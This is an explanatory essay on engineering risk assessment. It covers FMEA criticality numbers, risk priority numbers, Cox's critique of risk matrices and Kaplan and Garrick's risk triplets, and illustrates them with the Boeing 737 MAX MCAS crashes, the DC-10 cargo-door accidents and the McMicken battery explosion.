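On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the sensors differed by 59°. The crew discussed the switches that cut off the electric trim and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight data showed the electric trim working again. MCAS activated once more and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

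A different Lion Air crew had the same fault on the flight before the first accident, and landed safely. They worked through three checklists and cut off the electric trim, though the captain briefly turned it back on and the problem returned. Boeing was therefore right that pilots could save the aircraft, but the class needed them to do so almost every time. Suppose a bad sensor triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a Major condition. If one crew in ten then loses the aircraft, the rate of crashes is

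$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-1} = 10^{-6} \text{ per flight hour}$$

which is a thousand times the limit for a Catastrophic one. To stay within that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. A Catastrophic class would also have ruled out a design in which a single faulty sensor could bring down the aircraft.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a blog post about the hazard assessment, also objects that limiting how far MCAS could move the stabilizer meant little if it could activate repeatedly. It argues that the fault should therefore have been rated at least Hazardous. The FAA (2022), in a summary of its own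 review, listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim that MCAS could apply as separate safety issues.

Under the FAA's 2024 circular, which replaced one from 1988, manufacturers check that a warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew does the wrong thing or nothing. The FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error. An analyst may assume that the crew will succeed if the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. A manufacturer can therefore still make an assumption like Boeing's, but now has to do more to defend it.

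ISO's method would have made the assumption easier to see, because a car analyst scores the harm separately from controllability, the driver's chance of avoiding it. An aircraft severity class combines both judgements in one rating. The car analyst may still overestimate drivers, but a reviewer can check how the integrity level would change if the controllability score were wrong.

### The case for coarse classes

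A scale with four or five classes is quick to use. An analyst grading hundreds of failure modes rarely knows whether a given failure would kill three people or five, so a finer scale would require guessing. A coarse scale also leaves less room to argue than an estimate of expected deaths would. Once a manufacturer classifies a condition as Catastrophic, it has to show that no single failure can cause it, regardless of cost.

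The usual objection to severity classes is that they group very different harms together, as both military standards do, so engineers can't tell from the class which to prevent first. This matters less for aircraft, where the class serves as a threshold and every catastrophic condition has to meet the same strict limit. But that limit ignores the number of people at risk. A failure that would kill all 20 people on a small airliner and one that would kill all 500 on a large one may each occur once in a billion flight hours, although the expected deaths per hour are 25 times higher on the large one. Under the military standard, a programme can address the objection by writing its own severity definitions, if it gets formal approval.

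## Combining severity with likelihood

A failure that could kill someone once in a billion hours may matter less than one that injures someone every month, so engineers combine severity with likelihood. They usually calculate a criticality number, look the failure up in a coloured grid called a risk matrix, or multiply three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN). A full probabilistic assessment takes much more work but keeps information that these shortcuts lose.

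### The criticality number

After finishing the FMEA worksheet, analysts who follow the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-1629A calculate a number for each failure mode:

$$C = \beta \times \alpha \times \lambda \times t$$

- λ is the part's failure rate, counting every way it can fail.
- α is the fraction of those failures that happen in this particular mode.
- t is how long the part operates in the mission phase, in hours or operating cycles.
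- β is the probability that the failure mode, once it has happened, leads to the loss in its severity class.

Take a part that fails once in 100,000 hours (λ = 0.00001 per hour), on a mission of 100 hours. If 30% of its failures are in the mode under study, and half of those lead to the loss, then

$$C = 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.00001 \times 100 = 0.00015$$

or 1.5 losses in every 10,000 missions.

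Severity does not appear in the formula, so the analyst calculates C separately for each severity class, adding up only the modes in that class. In the Department of Defense's example, an electronic part has a base failure rate of 0.1 per million hours. The analyst multiplies this by 1.5 for the application, 40 for the environment and 1.2 for the part's quality, which gives 7.2. Two of the part's modes are in Category II, with α of 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 0.5 for both. For a one-hour phase, they contribute 1.08 and 0.72 expected losses per million, a total of 1.80. The other half of the part's failures are in Category IV, so this total excludes them. The environment factor alone multiplies the result by 40, so an error in it could easily be larger than any accuracy gained by estimating α carefully.

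β depends most on the analyst's judgement. The standard suggests 1 for an actual loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable loss, up to 0.1 for a possible one, and 0 for no effect, so two analysts who agree that a loss is "probable" can still differ almost tenfold. The Reliability Analysis Center illustrates β with a train whose brakes lock. Nine times in ten the train skids to a stop, and one time in ten it derails. If the brakes fail 0.01 times per million hours, half of those failures are lock-ups, and the journey takes 20 hours, C is 1 in 100 million for the derailment and 9 in 100 million for the stop. The guide criticises analysts who enter only the derailment, but it then adds the two numbers into one total for the failure mode. That total treats a derailment and a delay as the same thing. Keeping the severity classes apart, as the Department of Defense does, avoids this.

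The Department of Defense warns that criticality numbers are based on subjective judgements and are useful only for ranking. It also thinks the analysis is probably most valuable for planning maintenance and spare parts, where frequent failures matter even if they are mild.

### The risk priority number

Car makers have long used a method that doesn't require failure rates. A team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it will be to detect in later tests. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000, then works on the failure modes with the highest RPNs first.

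Suppose a brake failure that could kill the driver scores 10 for severity, but it is rare and easy to detect, so it scores 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection. Its risk priority number (RPN) is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A faulty window motor scores 4 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 5 for detection, so its RPN is 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. A company that acts only on RPNs of 100 or more would fix the window motor but not the brakes.

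The engineer John Bowles's 2003 article, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, calls the method "seriously flawed" from a technical perspective. The scores are ordinal, so they give only an order. A 10 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Any other rising series of numbers would express the same judgements equally well. For example, the team could label the ten severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The brake failure would then score 512 × 2 × 2 = 2,048 and the window 8 × 5 × 5 = 200, which reverses their order even though the team's judgement of each failure is the same.

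This doesn't prove that the brakes should come first. Suppose that an occurrence score of 2 means one car in a million and a score of 5 means one in 2,000. The window then fails 500 times as often as the brakes, but the occurrence score used in its RPN is only two and a half times as high. If enough windows fail, it might be right to spend more of the budget on the window motor, but the team can't tell from the RPN.

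Multiplication also creates ties between failures that have little in common. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are products of three scores, so many combinations share a product. Twenty-four combinations give 60, including a lethal failure that is certain to be caught (10, 6, 1) and a trivial one that nobody will notice (1, 6, 10). *An Alternative FMEA Method for Simple and Accurate Ranking of Failure Modes* (2011) lists another prominent criticism, that the scores are unweighted, so difficulty of detection counts as much as severity.

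In 2019 the US and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with action priorities. The team keeps the three scores but looks them up in a table, first by severity, then occurrence, then detection, to get a priority of High, Medium or Low. For a High priority, the team has to improve the controls or explain in writing why they are already good enough.

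| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal, rare, easy to detect | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
| Moderate, occasional | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | Low |
| Lethal, rare, hard to detect | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 | High |
| Moderate, fairly frequent | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 | Medium |

The new table corrects the order of the last two rows but not of the first two, which now tie. A team can therefore still give a low priority to a lethal failure if it thinks the failure is rare and its tests are good. The table is still an improvement, because people had to decide the priority of each combination instead of relying on arithmetic that the scores cannot support. HBK's *Examining Risk Priority Numbers in FMEA*, an article from a company that sells reliability software, still lists the RPN among the commonly used methods, along with action priorities and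 the simpler product of severity and occurrence.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a lookup table with two inputs, severity and likelihood. Its cells are usually green, yellow or red. In the Department of Defense's version, the criticality matrix, the analyst plots each failure mode by severity class on one axis and criticality number on the other, and deals first with those nearest the corner where both are highest.

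The Reliability Analysis Center recommends plotting each failure mode separately, because a part with many small failure modes can otherwise stand out more than a part with a single serious one. It also recommends splitting a mode that can have different effects. For example, a resistor might fail 0.5 times per million hours, with open circuits making up 75% of the failures. If every open circuit were catastrophic, the analyst would plot 0.375 in Category I. If only one in ten were catastrophic and the rest were minor, the analyst would plot 0.0375 in Category I and 0.3375 in Category IV.

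Analysts who lack failure rates give each failure mode one of five likelihood levels instead of a criticality number, from A (frequent) to E (extremely unlikely). The Department of Defense defines the levels by the mode's share of the item's overall probability of failure. A mode is frequent if its share is more than 20%. The Reliability Analysis Center considers these definitions incorrect, because an analyst without failure rates doesn't know the overall probability. The definitions can also mislead an analyst who does know it, since a mode that causes a quarter of a part's failures would be "frequent" even if the part fails once in a thousand years.

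In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that matrices can misrank risks even when they are filled in correctly. He defined risk as probability multiplied by consequence and examined how often a matrix would put two risks in the right order. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, in some cases less than 10%. In many pairs both risks get the same colour, and in others the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

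*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the US military's safety standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small leak has negligible severity, so its overall rating is Medium, while the large one is marginal or critical and rates High. But the small leak adds up to

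$$5 \times 24 \times 7 = 840 \text{ ounces} = 52.5 \text{ pounds}$$

a week, more than five times as much as the large one. The example assumes that only the total amount of fuel matters. If ten pounds at once could catch fire and an ounce could not, the matrix may have the order right.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most serious result concerns risks whose severity and frequency are negatively correlated, so that the worse failures are also the rarer ones. Consider a matrix with two categories on each axis. A loss is high if it exceeds $500,000, and a probability is high if it exceeds 50% a year. Two lows make a Low risk, two highs make a High risk, and one of each makes a Medium. Now suppose that an engineer has these three failure modes:

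| Failure mode | Loss | Chance per year | Rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump seizes | $400,000 | 35% | Low | $140,000 |
| Motor burns out | $650,000 | 10% | Medium | $65,000 |
| Seal leaks | $100,000 | 65% | Medium | $65,000 |

The matrix ranks the pump last, although its expected loss is more than twice that of either of the others. In each row, the loss in millions of dollars and the probability add up to 0.75. Whenever that is true, a failure mode rated Medium has an expected loss below $125,000, and one rated Low has an expected loss of at least $125,000. An engineer who used the matrix to choose between a Medium and a Low would therefore be wrong every time.

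If severity and frequency rise together, the same matrix works well. For example, if the probability always equals the loss in millions, no risk is rated Medium and every High risk is larger than every Low one. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that also sells risk software, quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful in such cases but that negative correlation may be common in practice. Negative correlation is likely in safety work because engineers have usually spent the most effort making the worst failures rare.

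Cox also asked how to colour a matrix so that it makes as few of these mistakes as possible. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains his three requirements:

- Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one.
- A small increase in both severity and probability should not move a risk straight from green to red.
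- Cells that cover similar amounts of risk should have the same colour, at least for red and green.

The first requirement implies that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. If they did share an edge, the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would slope downwards, since a higher severity needs a lower probability to give the same product. Part of the green cell would then lie above the curve and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones.

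With three colours and three categories on each axis, only one pattern meets all three requirements:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

Few safety engineers would accept green for the bottom right cell. If both axes run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, that cell includes a failure of the highest severity with a 33% chance of happening. Its risk, severity times likelihood, is 0.33, while a yellow failure in the middle cell can have a risk as low as 0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.12. Even the best colouring ranks many pairs of failures wrongly.

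Categories of equal width work poorly for safety analysis because the probabilities that matter range over many powers of ten. If each category covers a factor of ten, the lines of equal risk become straight diagonals, which fit the grid much better. But each cell still covers a hundredfold range of risk, and an "extremely unlikely" bottom category with no lower limit includes risks that are practically zero.

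### The case for keeping matrices

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on real data. They took twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood in Canada, with frequencies from less than one in a million to 90%. They scored severity from 10 to 100,000 and divided both axes into steps of a factor of ten. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), which is the condition Cox described. Even so, the matrix correctly ranked every infection rated medium above every one rated low. The researchers had to invent data points from a curve fitted to the real ones to produce a mistake. They concluded that people should keep using matrices, but to inform decisions rather than drive them.

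The study shows that negative correlation does not by itself make a matrix fail. The result also depends on where the risks fall relative to the edges of the cells. But the test was mild. None of the infections rated high or very high, probably because blood services had already dealt with the worst dangers. Vatanpour and colleagues also used the same severity scores for the matrix and for the "real" risks they compared it with, which made the two likely to agree. Even so, the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk.

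Other defenders blame the users. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations, and says they can mislead when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. This is surely true, but it doesn't answer Cox, whose examples involve no user mistakes. Better design would help more. According to a review in JPT, an oil industry magazine, most of the papers it covered had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. In weather forecasting, *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) responds to the danger of "potentially perverse warning outcomes" with a framework for using matrices coherently and checking the warnings afterwards.

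A more fundamental reply is that a matrix need not represent a multiplication, as Glen Alleman argued in a comment on the Eight to Late post. His crewed spaceflight programme defined five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms for each class of risk, and a board then decided what to do about each risk. Cox's proofs are a weaker objection to a matrix like this, because its users never claimed to rank risks by expected loss. But they then need another basis for assigning the colours, and a board that has to divide a fixed budget will eventually have to compare two yellow cells.

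Matrices are also poor at showing how risks add up. Vatanpour and colleagues note that the international standard on risk assessment techniques lists this as a limitation, since no particular number of low risks makes a medium one. A system could be unacceptably dangerous even if it had a hundred failure modes that were all rated low risk. This is why aircraft makers start from a limit for the whole aircraft and divide it among the failure conditions.

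### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed a definition of risk in 1981 that does not require anyone to reduce it to a colour or a single number. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, they said that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet

$$\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle$$

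in which *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability or frequency and *x* its consequence. The risk is the complete set of triplets. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance.

To compare whole systems, the analyst sorts the scenarios by consequence and adds up the frequencies from the worst one backwards. For an imaginary chemical plant, the result might look like this:

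| Scenario | Frequency per year | Deaths | Frequency of at least that many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash fire | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0111 |
| Tank fire | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0011 |
| Explosion | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0001 |

Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives a curve of frequency against consequence, like those the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had already used for nuclear plants. The expected number of deaths is 0.03 a year, and each scenario contributes a third of it. The curve shows that the plant could kill a hundred people at once, which a reader couldn't tell from the expected number alone.

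Kaplan and Garrick also separated how often something happens from how sure the analyst is of that frequency. An analyst who is unsure should draw several curves and say how much confidence to place in each. Because no list of scenarios is complete, they suggested adding a category for everything the analyst had not thought of. This makes the gap visible, but the analyst still has to guess how large it is.

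A full assessment needs much more data and time than a matrix does. If the frequencies are little better than guesses, a precise-looking curve can give managers too much confidence. But the analyst has at least written the guesses down as numbers, so a reviewer can change one and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with a matrix cell that is only marked yellow.

### Equal expected deaths, unequal extremes

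Suppose that two failure modes each cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year:

| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths each time | 1 | 10,000 |
| Frequency | Once in 10 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence in 50 years | 99% | 0.05% |

An analyst using MIL-STD-1629A would put both modes in Category I, because both can kill. A's criticality number would then be 10,000 times B's, because it measures how often the loss happens, regardless of its size. Ranking by expected deaths would make them equal. There are good reasons to rank B higher than A.

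The harm from a disaster may grow faster than the number of deaths. A town can cope with one death, but ten thousand would overwhelm its hospitals and might leave too few people to run or rebuild it. Some losses are also permanent, so a society cannot recover from them in the long periods between accidents.

Another is that nobody can check the estimate for B. If A were really a hundred times more frequent, it would kill about ten people a year and everyone would soon notice. If B were really a hundred times more frequent, or once in 1,000 years, there would still be a 95% chance of seeing nothing for 50 years. Suppose that an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the estimate for B is wrong by this much. The average frequency is then

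$$0.9 \times 10^{-5} + 0.1 \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

per year, and B's expected deaths rise from 0.1 to about 1.1 a year. This seems the stronger reason of the two, because it applies even if every death counts equally and a disaster does no additional harm.

The argument against giving extra weight to disasters is that it can increase expected deaths. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants have limited the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people to 10⁻³/N² per year, for N of at least 10. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must therefore be a hundred times rarer. A plant that could kill ten people once in 100,000 years just meets the limit, with 0.0001 expected deaths a year. One that could kill a hundred people once in 5 million years exceeds the limit by a factor of two, although its expected deaths are only a fifth as high. A regulator who enforces the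 limit accepts more expected deaths to make disasters rarer. Whether that is justified depends on how much worse a hundred deaths at once are than a hundred separate ones, which can't be determined by calculating risk.

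## When what follows a failure, or a safeguard, does more harm than the failure itself

The chance that a failure leads to a serious loss, the β of the criticality number, can depend more on what is next to the failed part than on the part itself. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, an airliner that entered service in 1971, could crash if its rear cargo door opened in flight, because of how the manufacturer had built the cabin floor above the door.

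### The DC-10's door and floor

The DC-10's aft cargo door opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft pushed it open. The FAA's *AC 25.783-1A* (2005) distinguishes a door's latches, which hold it closed, from its locks, which stop the latches from disengaging. On the DC-10, an electric actuator turned four latches around rollers on the door sill. If the latches went past a point engineers call over-centre, pressure on the door could not push them back. According to the French investigators' analysis, reposted on a blog as *4.1 Analysis of the process of ejection of the aft cargo door* (2008), pressure could drive the whole linkage backwards if the latches stopped just short of that point.

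After the latches closed, a ground worker pulled down a handle on the outside of the door. The handle moved a lock pin behind each latch, closed a small vent door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit. The vent door was a safeguard that was meant to stay open if the pins could not go in, which would keep the aircraft from building up pressure.

The DC-10's cabin and hold normally had the same air pressure, so the floor between them only had to carry people and seats. If the hold suddenly lost its air, the cabin's air would press down on the floor. A floor strong enough to withstand that pressure would have been too heavy to be economical, according to *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article on the ethics of the aircraft's design. The cables that controlled the rudder, elevators and tail engine ran through the floor's beams.

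Engineers knew about this danger before the DC-10 carried any passengers. Convair, a division of General Dynamics, built the fuselage and its doors as a subcontractor. Eddy, Potter and Page (1976), in *Destination Disaster*, report that Convair drafted an FMEA of the cargo doors in 1969 and found nine sequences of failures that could endanger life. In one of them, the door closed without locking, the warning light went out anyway, and the door opened in flight, possibly causing the floor to collapse. Convair put this sequence in Class IV, the worst on its scale (in MIL-STD-1629A, Category IV is the mildest). The draft went to McDonnell Douglas, but according to Eddy and colleagues, the analyses that McDonnell Douglas then gave the FAA did not mention the hazard.

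*Designed for Disaster* (Design News, 2009) recounts that in July 1970 the door blew off during a ground pressure test and the floor collapsed.

### Windsor, 1972

On 12 June 1972, a ground worker in Detroit had trouble closing the rear cargo door of American Airlines flight 96. Low voltage had stopped the actuator with the latches about three-sixteenths of an inch short of fully closed. The handle would not go down until he pushed it with his knee. The vent door still sat slightly crooked, but a mechanic approved the aircraft for departure.

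The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) reports that, in tests, about 120 pounds of force could stow the handle without engaging the lock pins. The same force bent part of the mechanism enough to touch the switch that turned off the warning light. One hard push could defeat the lock, the vent door and the light, which had looked like separate protections.

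The latches held until the aircraft reached 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Two bolts in the door were by then taking a load that they should never have carried. McDonnell Douglas calculated that they would break at a pressure difference of about 4.5 pounds per square inch. When they broke, the door flew open and the hold lost its air. At that pressure difference, the force on each square foot of the cabin floor would be

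$$4.5 \times 144 = 648 \text{ pounds}$$

or nearly 65,000 pounds on a section ten feet square. Part of the floor collapsed into the hold. The NTSB found that this hold had no relief vents to let the cabin's air escape, although other holds on the same aircraft did.

The floor broke two of the four elevator cables, and the pilots had to pull hard to get any response from the other two. It jammed the rudder to the right and cut the controls of the tail engine. All three hydraulic systems and the ailerons on the wings still worked. The captain, Bryce McCormick, had worried about losing the DC-10's hydraulics and had spent hours in a simulator learning to steer it with its engines, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s*. He and his crew landed in Detroit at about 160 knots and ran partly off the runway. Eleven people had minor injuries, mostly from the evacuation slides.

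### Who knew, and what they did

In July 1972, the NTSB recommended that the DC-10 have a lock that nobody could close unless the pins were fully engaged. It also recommended relief vents between the cabin and the rear hold, because a sudden loss of pressure in the hold "for any reason" should not endanger the flight. John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, replied the next day that complete venting might not be feasible. The NTSB later pointed out that even partial venting could reduce the damage to the cables.

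FAA staff had begun preparing an airworthiness directive, an order with the force of law. Shaffer instead agreed with McDonnell Douglas that it would send airlines service bulletins, which only recommend changes. *DC-10 Case* attributes this to the FAA's duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. A public order would have helped Lockheed, whose TriStar was competing with the DC-10 in a market that probably had room for only one.

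The bulletins recommended heavier wiring for the actuator, a one-inch window over one of the lock pins, and a support plate to stop people from forcing the handle. According to Design News, McDonnell Douglas marked the window bulletin as an alert but sent out the plate bulletin as routine. None of these changes would have strengthened or vented the floor.

Dan Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, objected to this approach in a memo of 27 June 1972 to J. B. Hurt, who managed the company's DC-10 support programme. Applegate called the changes "Bandaid fixes" and reminded Hurt of the 1970 test. He thought doors would inevitably come open over the next 20 years and expected this to "usually result in the loss of the airplane", as MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* quotes him. His most important argument was about the floor, because even with a perfect door, a bomb or a collision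 could make a hole in the hold and have the same result.

Convair's managers did not pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas. *DC-10 Case* blames a clause in the contract, under which Convair had to raise any disagreement at the design stage or pay for later changes. Design News says the managers assumed that McDonnell Douglas already knew. Both explanations could be true, since McDonnell Douglas had seen the 1970 test and the Windsor accident, but neither was a reason to think that Applegate was wrong.

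### Paris, 1974

On 3 March 1974, Turkish Airlines flight 981 left Paris for London with 346 people on board. McDonnell Douglas's records showed that this DC-10 had the support plate, but investigators found nobody had installed it. Someone had also adjusted the lock pins incorrectly, so the handle could go down without unusual force. The worker who closed the door noticed nothing wrong, and nobody checked the pins through the window. Design News says the worker had never learned what the window was for.

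The door came off at about 11,000 feet. This time there were rows of occupied seats on the floor above it. Two sets of three seats fell out of the aircraft with six people in them, and the collapsing floor cut all the cables to the elevators and the horizontal stabilizer, according to the FAA. The aircraft hit the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later, and everyone on board died.

| | Windsor, 1972 | Paris, 1974 |
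|---|---|---|
| Where the door opened | 11,750 feet | About 11,000 feet |
| What was on the floor above it | An empty lounge | Occupied rows of seats |
| Elevator cables afterwards | Two of four usable | None usable |
| Deaths | 0 of 67 | 346 of 346 |

French investigators concluded that the relief vents between the cabin and the hold were too small, while the NTSB had found none on the Windsor aircraft. The explanation of the two accidents is the same either way, because the air could not get out of the cabin quickly enough. *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, a summary on the website of France's air accident bureau, the BEA, gives the same chain of events, in which the door failed, then the floor, then the controls.

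In this report's terms, the floor's collapse was a consequential failure, because the open door caused it, and also a secondary failure, because the load was greater than the floor's designers had allowed for. The door failed in almost the same way in both accidents. The results differed mainly because of the damage to the cables, which depended partly on how an airline had arranged its seats. An analyst filling in a worksheet for the door would have had little reason to consider the seating layout.

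### An event tree for the door

An event tree starts with a failure and branches at each point where the outcome could differ. The one below starts with the DC-10's door coming open at altitude. Its probabilities are illustrative, not estimates from accident data.

```
Rear cargo door opens in flight
|
+-- Floor holds (0.10)
|     +-- Crew lands (0.99) ................. 0.099  landing
|     +-- Crew loses the aircraft (0.01) .... 0.001  LOSS
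|
+-- Floor collapses (0.90)
      +-- Some tail cables work (0.50)
      |     +-- Crew lands (0.70) ........... 0.315  landing, as at Windsor
      |     +-- Crew loses aircraft (0.30) .. 0.135  LOSS
      |
      +-- No tail cables work (0.50) ........ 0.450  LOSS, as at Paris
```

The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and then adds up the paths that end in a loss:

$$0.001 + 0.135 + 0.450 = 0.586$$

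So on these numbers an open door destroys the aircraft about 59% of the time. To see how much of this is due to the floor, let *c* be the chance that it collapses and leave the other probabilities alone. Then

$$P(\text{loss}) = 0.01(1 - c) + (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3)\,c = 0.01(1-c) + 0.65c$$

If vents and stronger beams reduce *c* from 0.90 to 0.05, the chance of losing the aircraft falls by a factor of about 14, from 0.586 to 0.042, even though the door is as likely to open as before.

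MIL-STD-1629A classifies a failure by its worst potential consequence, so the door would be in Category I with or without the vents, since an open door could still destroy the aircraft. The improvement would appear only in β, which would drop from about 0.59 to 0.04. An engineer who looked only at the severity class would see no benefit from the vents, even though the most likely result of an open door had changed from a crash to an emergency landing.

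The tree also gives a rough limit on how often the door could open. To keep losses to no more than one in a billion flight hours, the door could open in flight at most once in 586 million hours on a DC-10 with the weak floor, or once in 42 million hours on one with the better floor. In service, the doors opened in flight twice in less than three years.

Relying on the door alone was also risky because airlines might not receive or apply every modification. Suppose that a new lock makes a door ten times less likely to open, but one aircraft in ten never gets it. The average rate then falls only to

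$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$$

of its old value, and almost all the remaining openings that the lock could have prevented would happen on the aircraft without it. Better floors could miss some aircraft too, but an aircraft would then usually need to lack both modifications to be as dangerous as the original.

### What changed after Paris

The FAA made the 1972 bulletins compulsory within days of the crash. This was its first mandatory action on the door, the NTSB (1974) noted in a letter to the agency. NTSB staff had inspected several modified aircraft and found the lock pins hard to see through the new window, even with a flashlight. The FAA soon also required a redesigned lock that kept the vent door from closing unless the latches had engaged and locked. McDonnell Douglas had issued a bulletin for this lock in October 1973, more than four months before the crash. Another FAA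 order, *74-12-07 McDonnell Douglas* (1974), gave airlines until 1 December 1974 to modify the vent doors and make other changes.

The floor took longer. In 1975 the FAA ordered changes to the DC-10, the Lockheed TriStar, the Boeing 747 and the Airbus A300, so that their floors would not collapse if a large hole suddenly opened in the fuselage. It later put a formula in its design rules for the size of hole that a new aircraft must survive. The hole's area in square feet is

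$$H_0 = P A_s, \qquad P = \frac{A_s}{6240} + 0.024$$

where *A*ₛ is the largest cross-section of the pressurised fuselage. A fuselage 12 feet across has a cross-section of about 113 square feet, and must survive a hole of just under 5 square feet. For one 20 feet across, roughly the width of the DC-10, the formula gives about 23 square feet, but the FAA caps the requirement at 20. That is approximately the size of the DC-10's rear cargo door.

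The rule is useful because it applies regardless of what made the hole, as Applegate and the NTSB had wanted. But a door that opens in flight is still dangerous. On 24 February 1989, a forward cargo door came off United Airlines flight 811, a Boeing 747, above 22,000 feet. The crew landed in Honolulu, but the escaping air had carried nine passengers out of the plane. The flight is a poor test of the new floors, because the 747's layout and door position differed from the DC-10's. According to the FAA's own history, it did not review the doors of other airliners after Paris, but only after this accident and another in 1989.

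Vents can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2003 the FAA ordered new insulation blankets for some Boeing 767s because the existing ones could interfere with venting under the floor, which could damage the control cables. The order affected about 739 aircraft worldwide.

It is uncertain whether a compulsory order in 1972 would have prevented the Paris crash. The French commission recommended that authorities use such orders whenever safety could be at serious risk, whatever the cost. The FAA notes that the aircraft's records already listed the work as complete, so an order to do the same work might have changed nothing. This is a fair point about the lock, but if the FAA had also ordered floor vents in 1972, an aircraft with a badly adjusted door might still have landed.

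In two later DC-10 accidents, one failure again disabled the systems that should have limited its effects. In Chicago in 1979, an engine broke off and damaged the wing. That engine had been powering the devices that would have warned the pilots, and 273 people died. In 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine broke apart near Sioux City, Iowa, and its fragments drained all three hydraulic systems. *DC-10 Case* puts the deaths there at 111 and argues that none of these failures need have destroyed the aircraft. Having three hydraulic systems protects well against a leaking pipe, but much less well against fragments that can cut all three in the same place.

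### The McMicken battery explosion

At the McMicken battery plant in Surprise, Arizona, the fire-suppression system worked as designed but did not stop the battery from overheating. The plant, run by the utility Arizona Public Service, stored electricity in a container of more than 10,000 lithium-ion cells made by LG Chem. Shortly before 5 p.m. on 19 April 2019, a cell went into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up chemical reactions that produce more heat. Smoke detectors triggered the suppression system, which filled the container with Novec 1230, an agent that puts out flames.

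Thermal runaway doesn't need a flame and can continue without outside air. The heat spread from cell to cell through one rack. The cells gave off hydrogen, carbon monoxide and other flammable gases, which collected because the container had no ventilation system to remove them. Firefighters waited until gas readings outside had fallen and they could no longer see vapour escaping. They opened the door about three hours after the first cell failed. A few minutes later the gas exploded and seriously injured four of them.

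DNV GL investigated for the utility and concluded, in *McMicken Battery Energy Storage System Event Technical Analysis and Recommendations* (2020), that the first cell probably failed from the inside, because lithium metal had built up into dendrites, branching growths that can cause a short circuit. The fire had destroyed that cell, so DNV GL relied on voltage records and on deposits in similar cells. LG Chem's consultants, Exponent, thought the heat had more likely come from outside the cell, for example from electrical arcing.

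Each company's investigator reached the conclusion that suited its client better, and neither could examine the first cell in its original state, so it would be reasonable to leave the cause open. Most of the safety lessons don't depend on it. DNV GL also blamed problems that would have mattered just as much if arcing had heated the first cell: the lack of barriers between cells, a suppression system that could not stop thermal runaway, the lack of ventilation, and an emergency plan with no procedure for entering the container.

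McKinnon, DeCrane and Kerber (2020) examined the accident from the firefighters' perspective in *Four Firefighters Injured in Lithium-Ion Battery Energy Storage System Explosion*, for UL's Firefighter Safety Research Institute. They noted that the crew could not measure the gas inside the container without opening the door, and that the container had no panels to release the pressure of an explosion.

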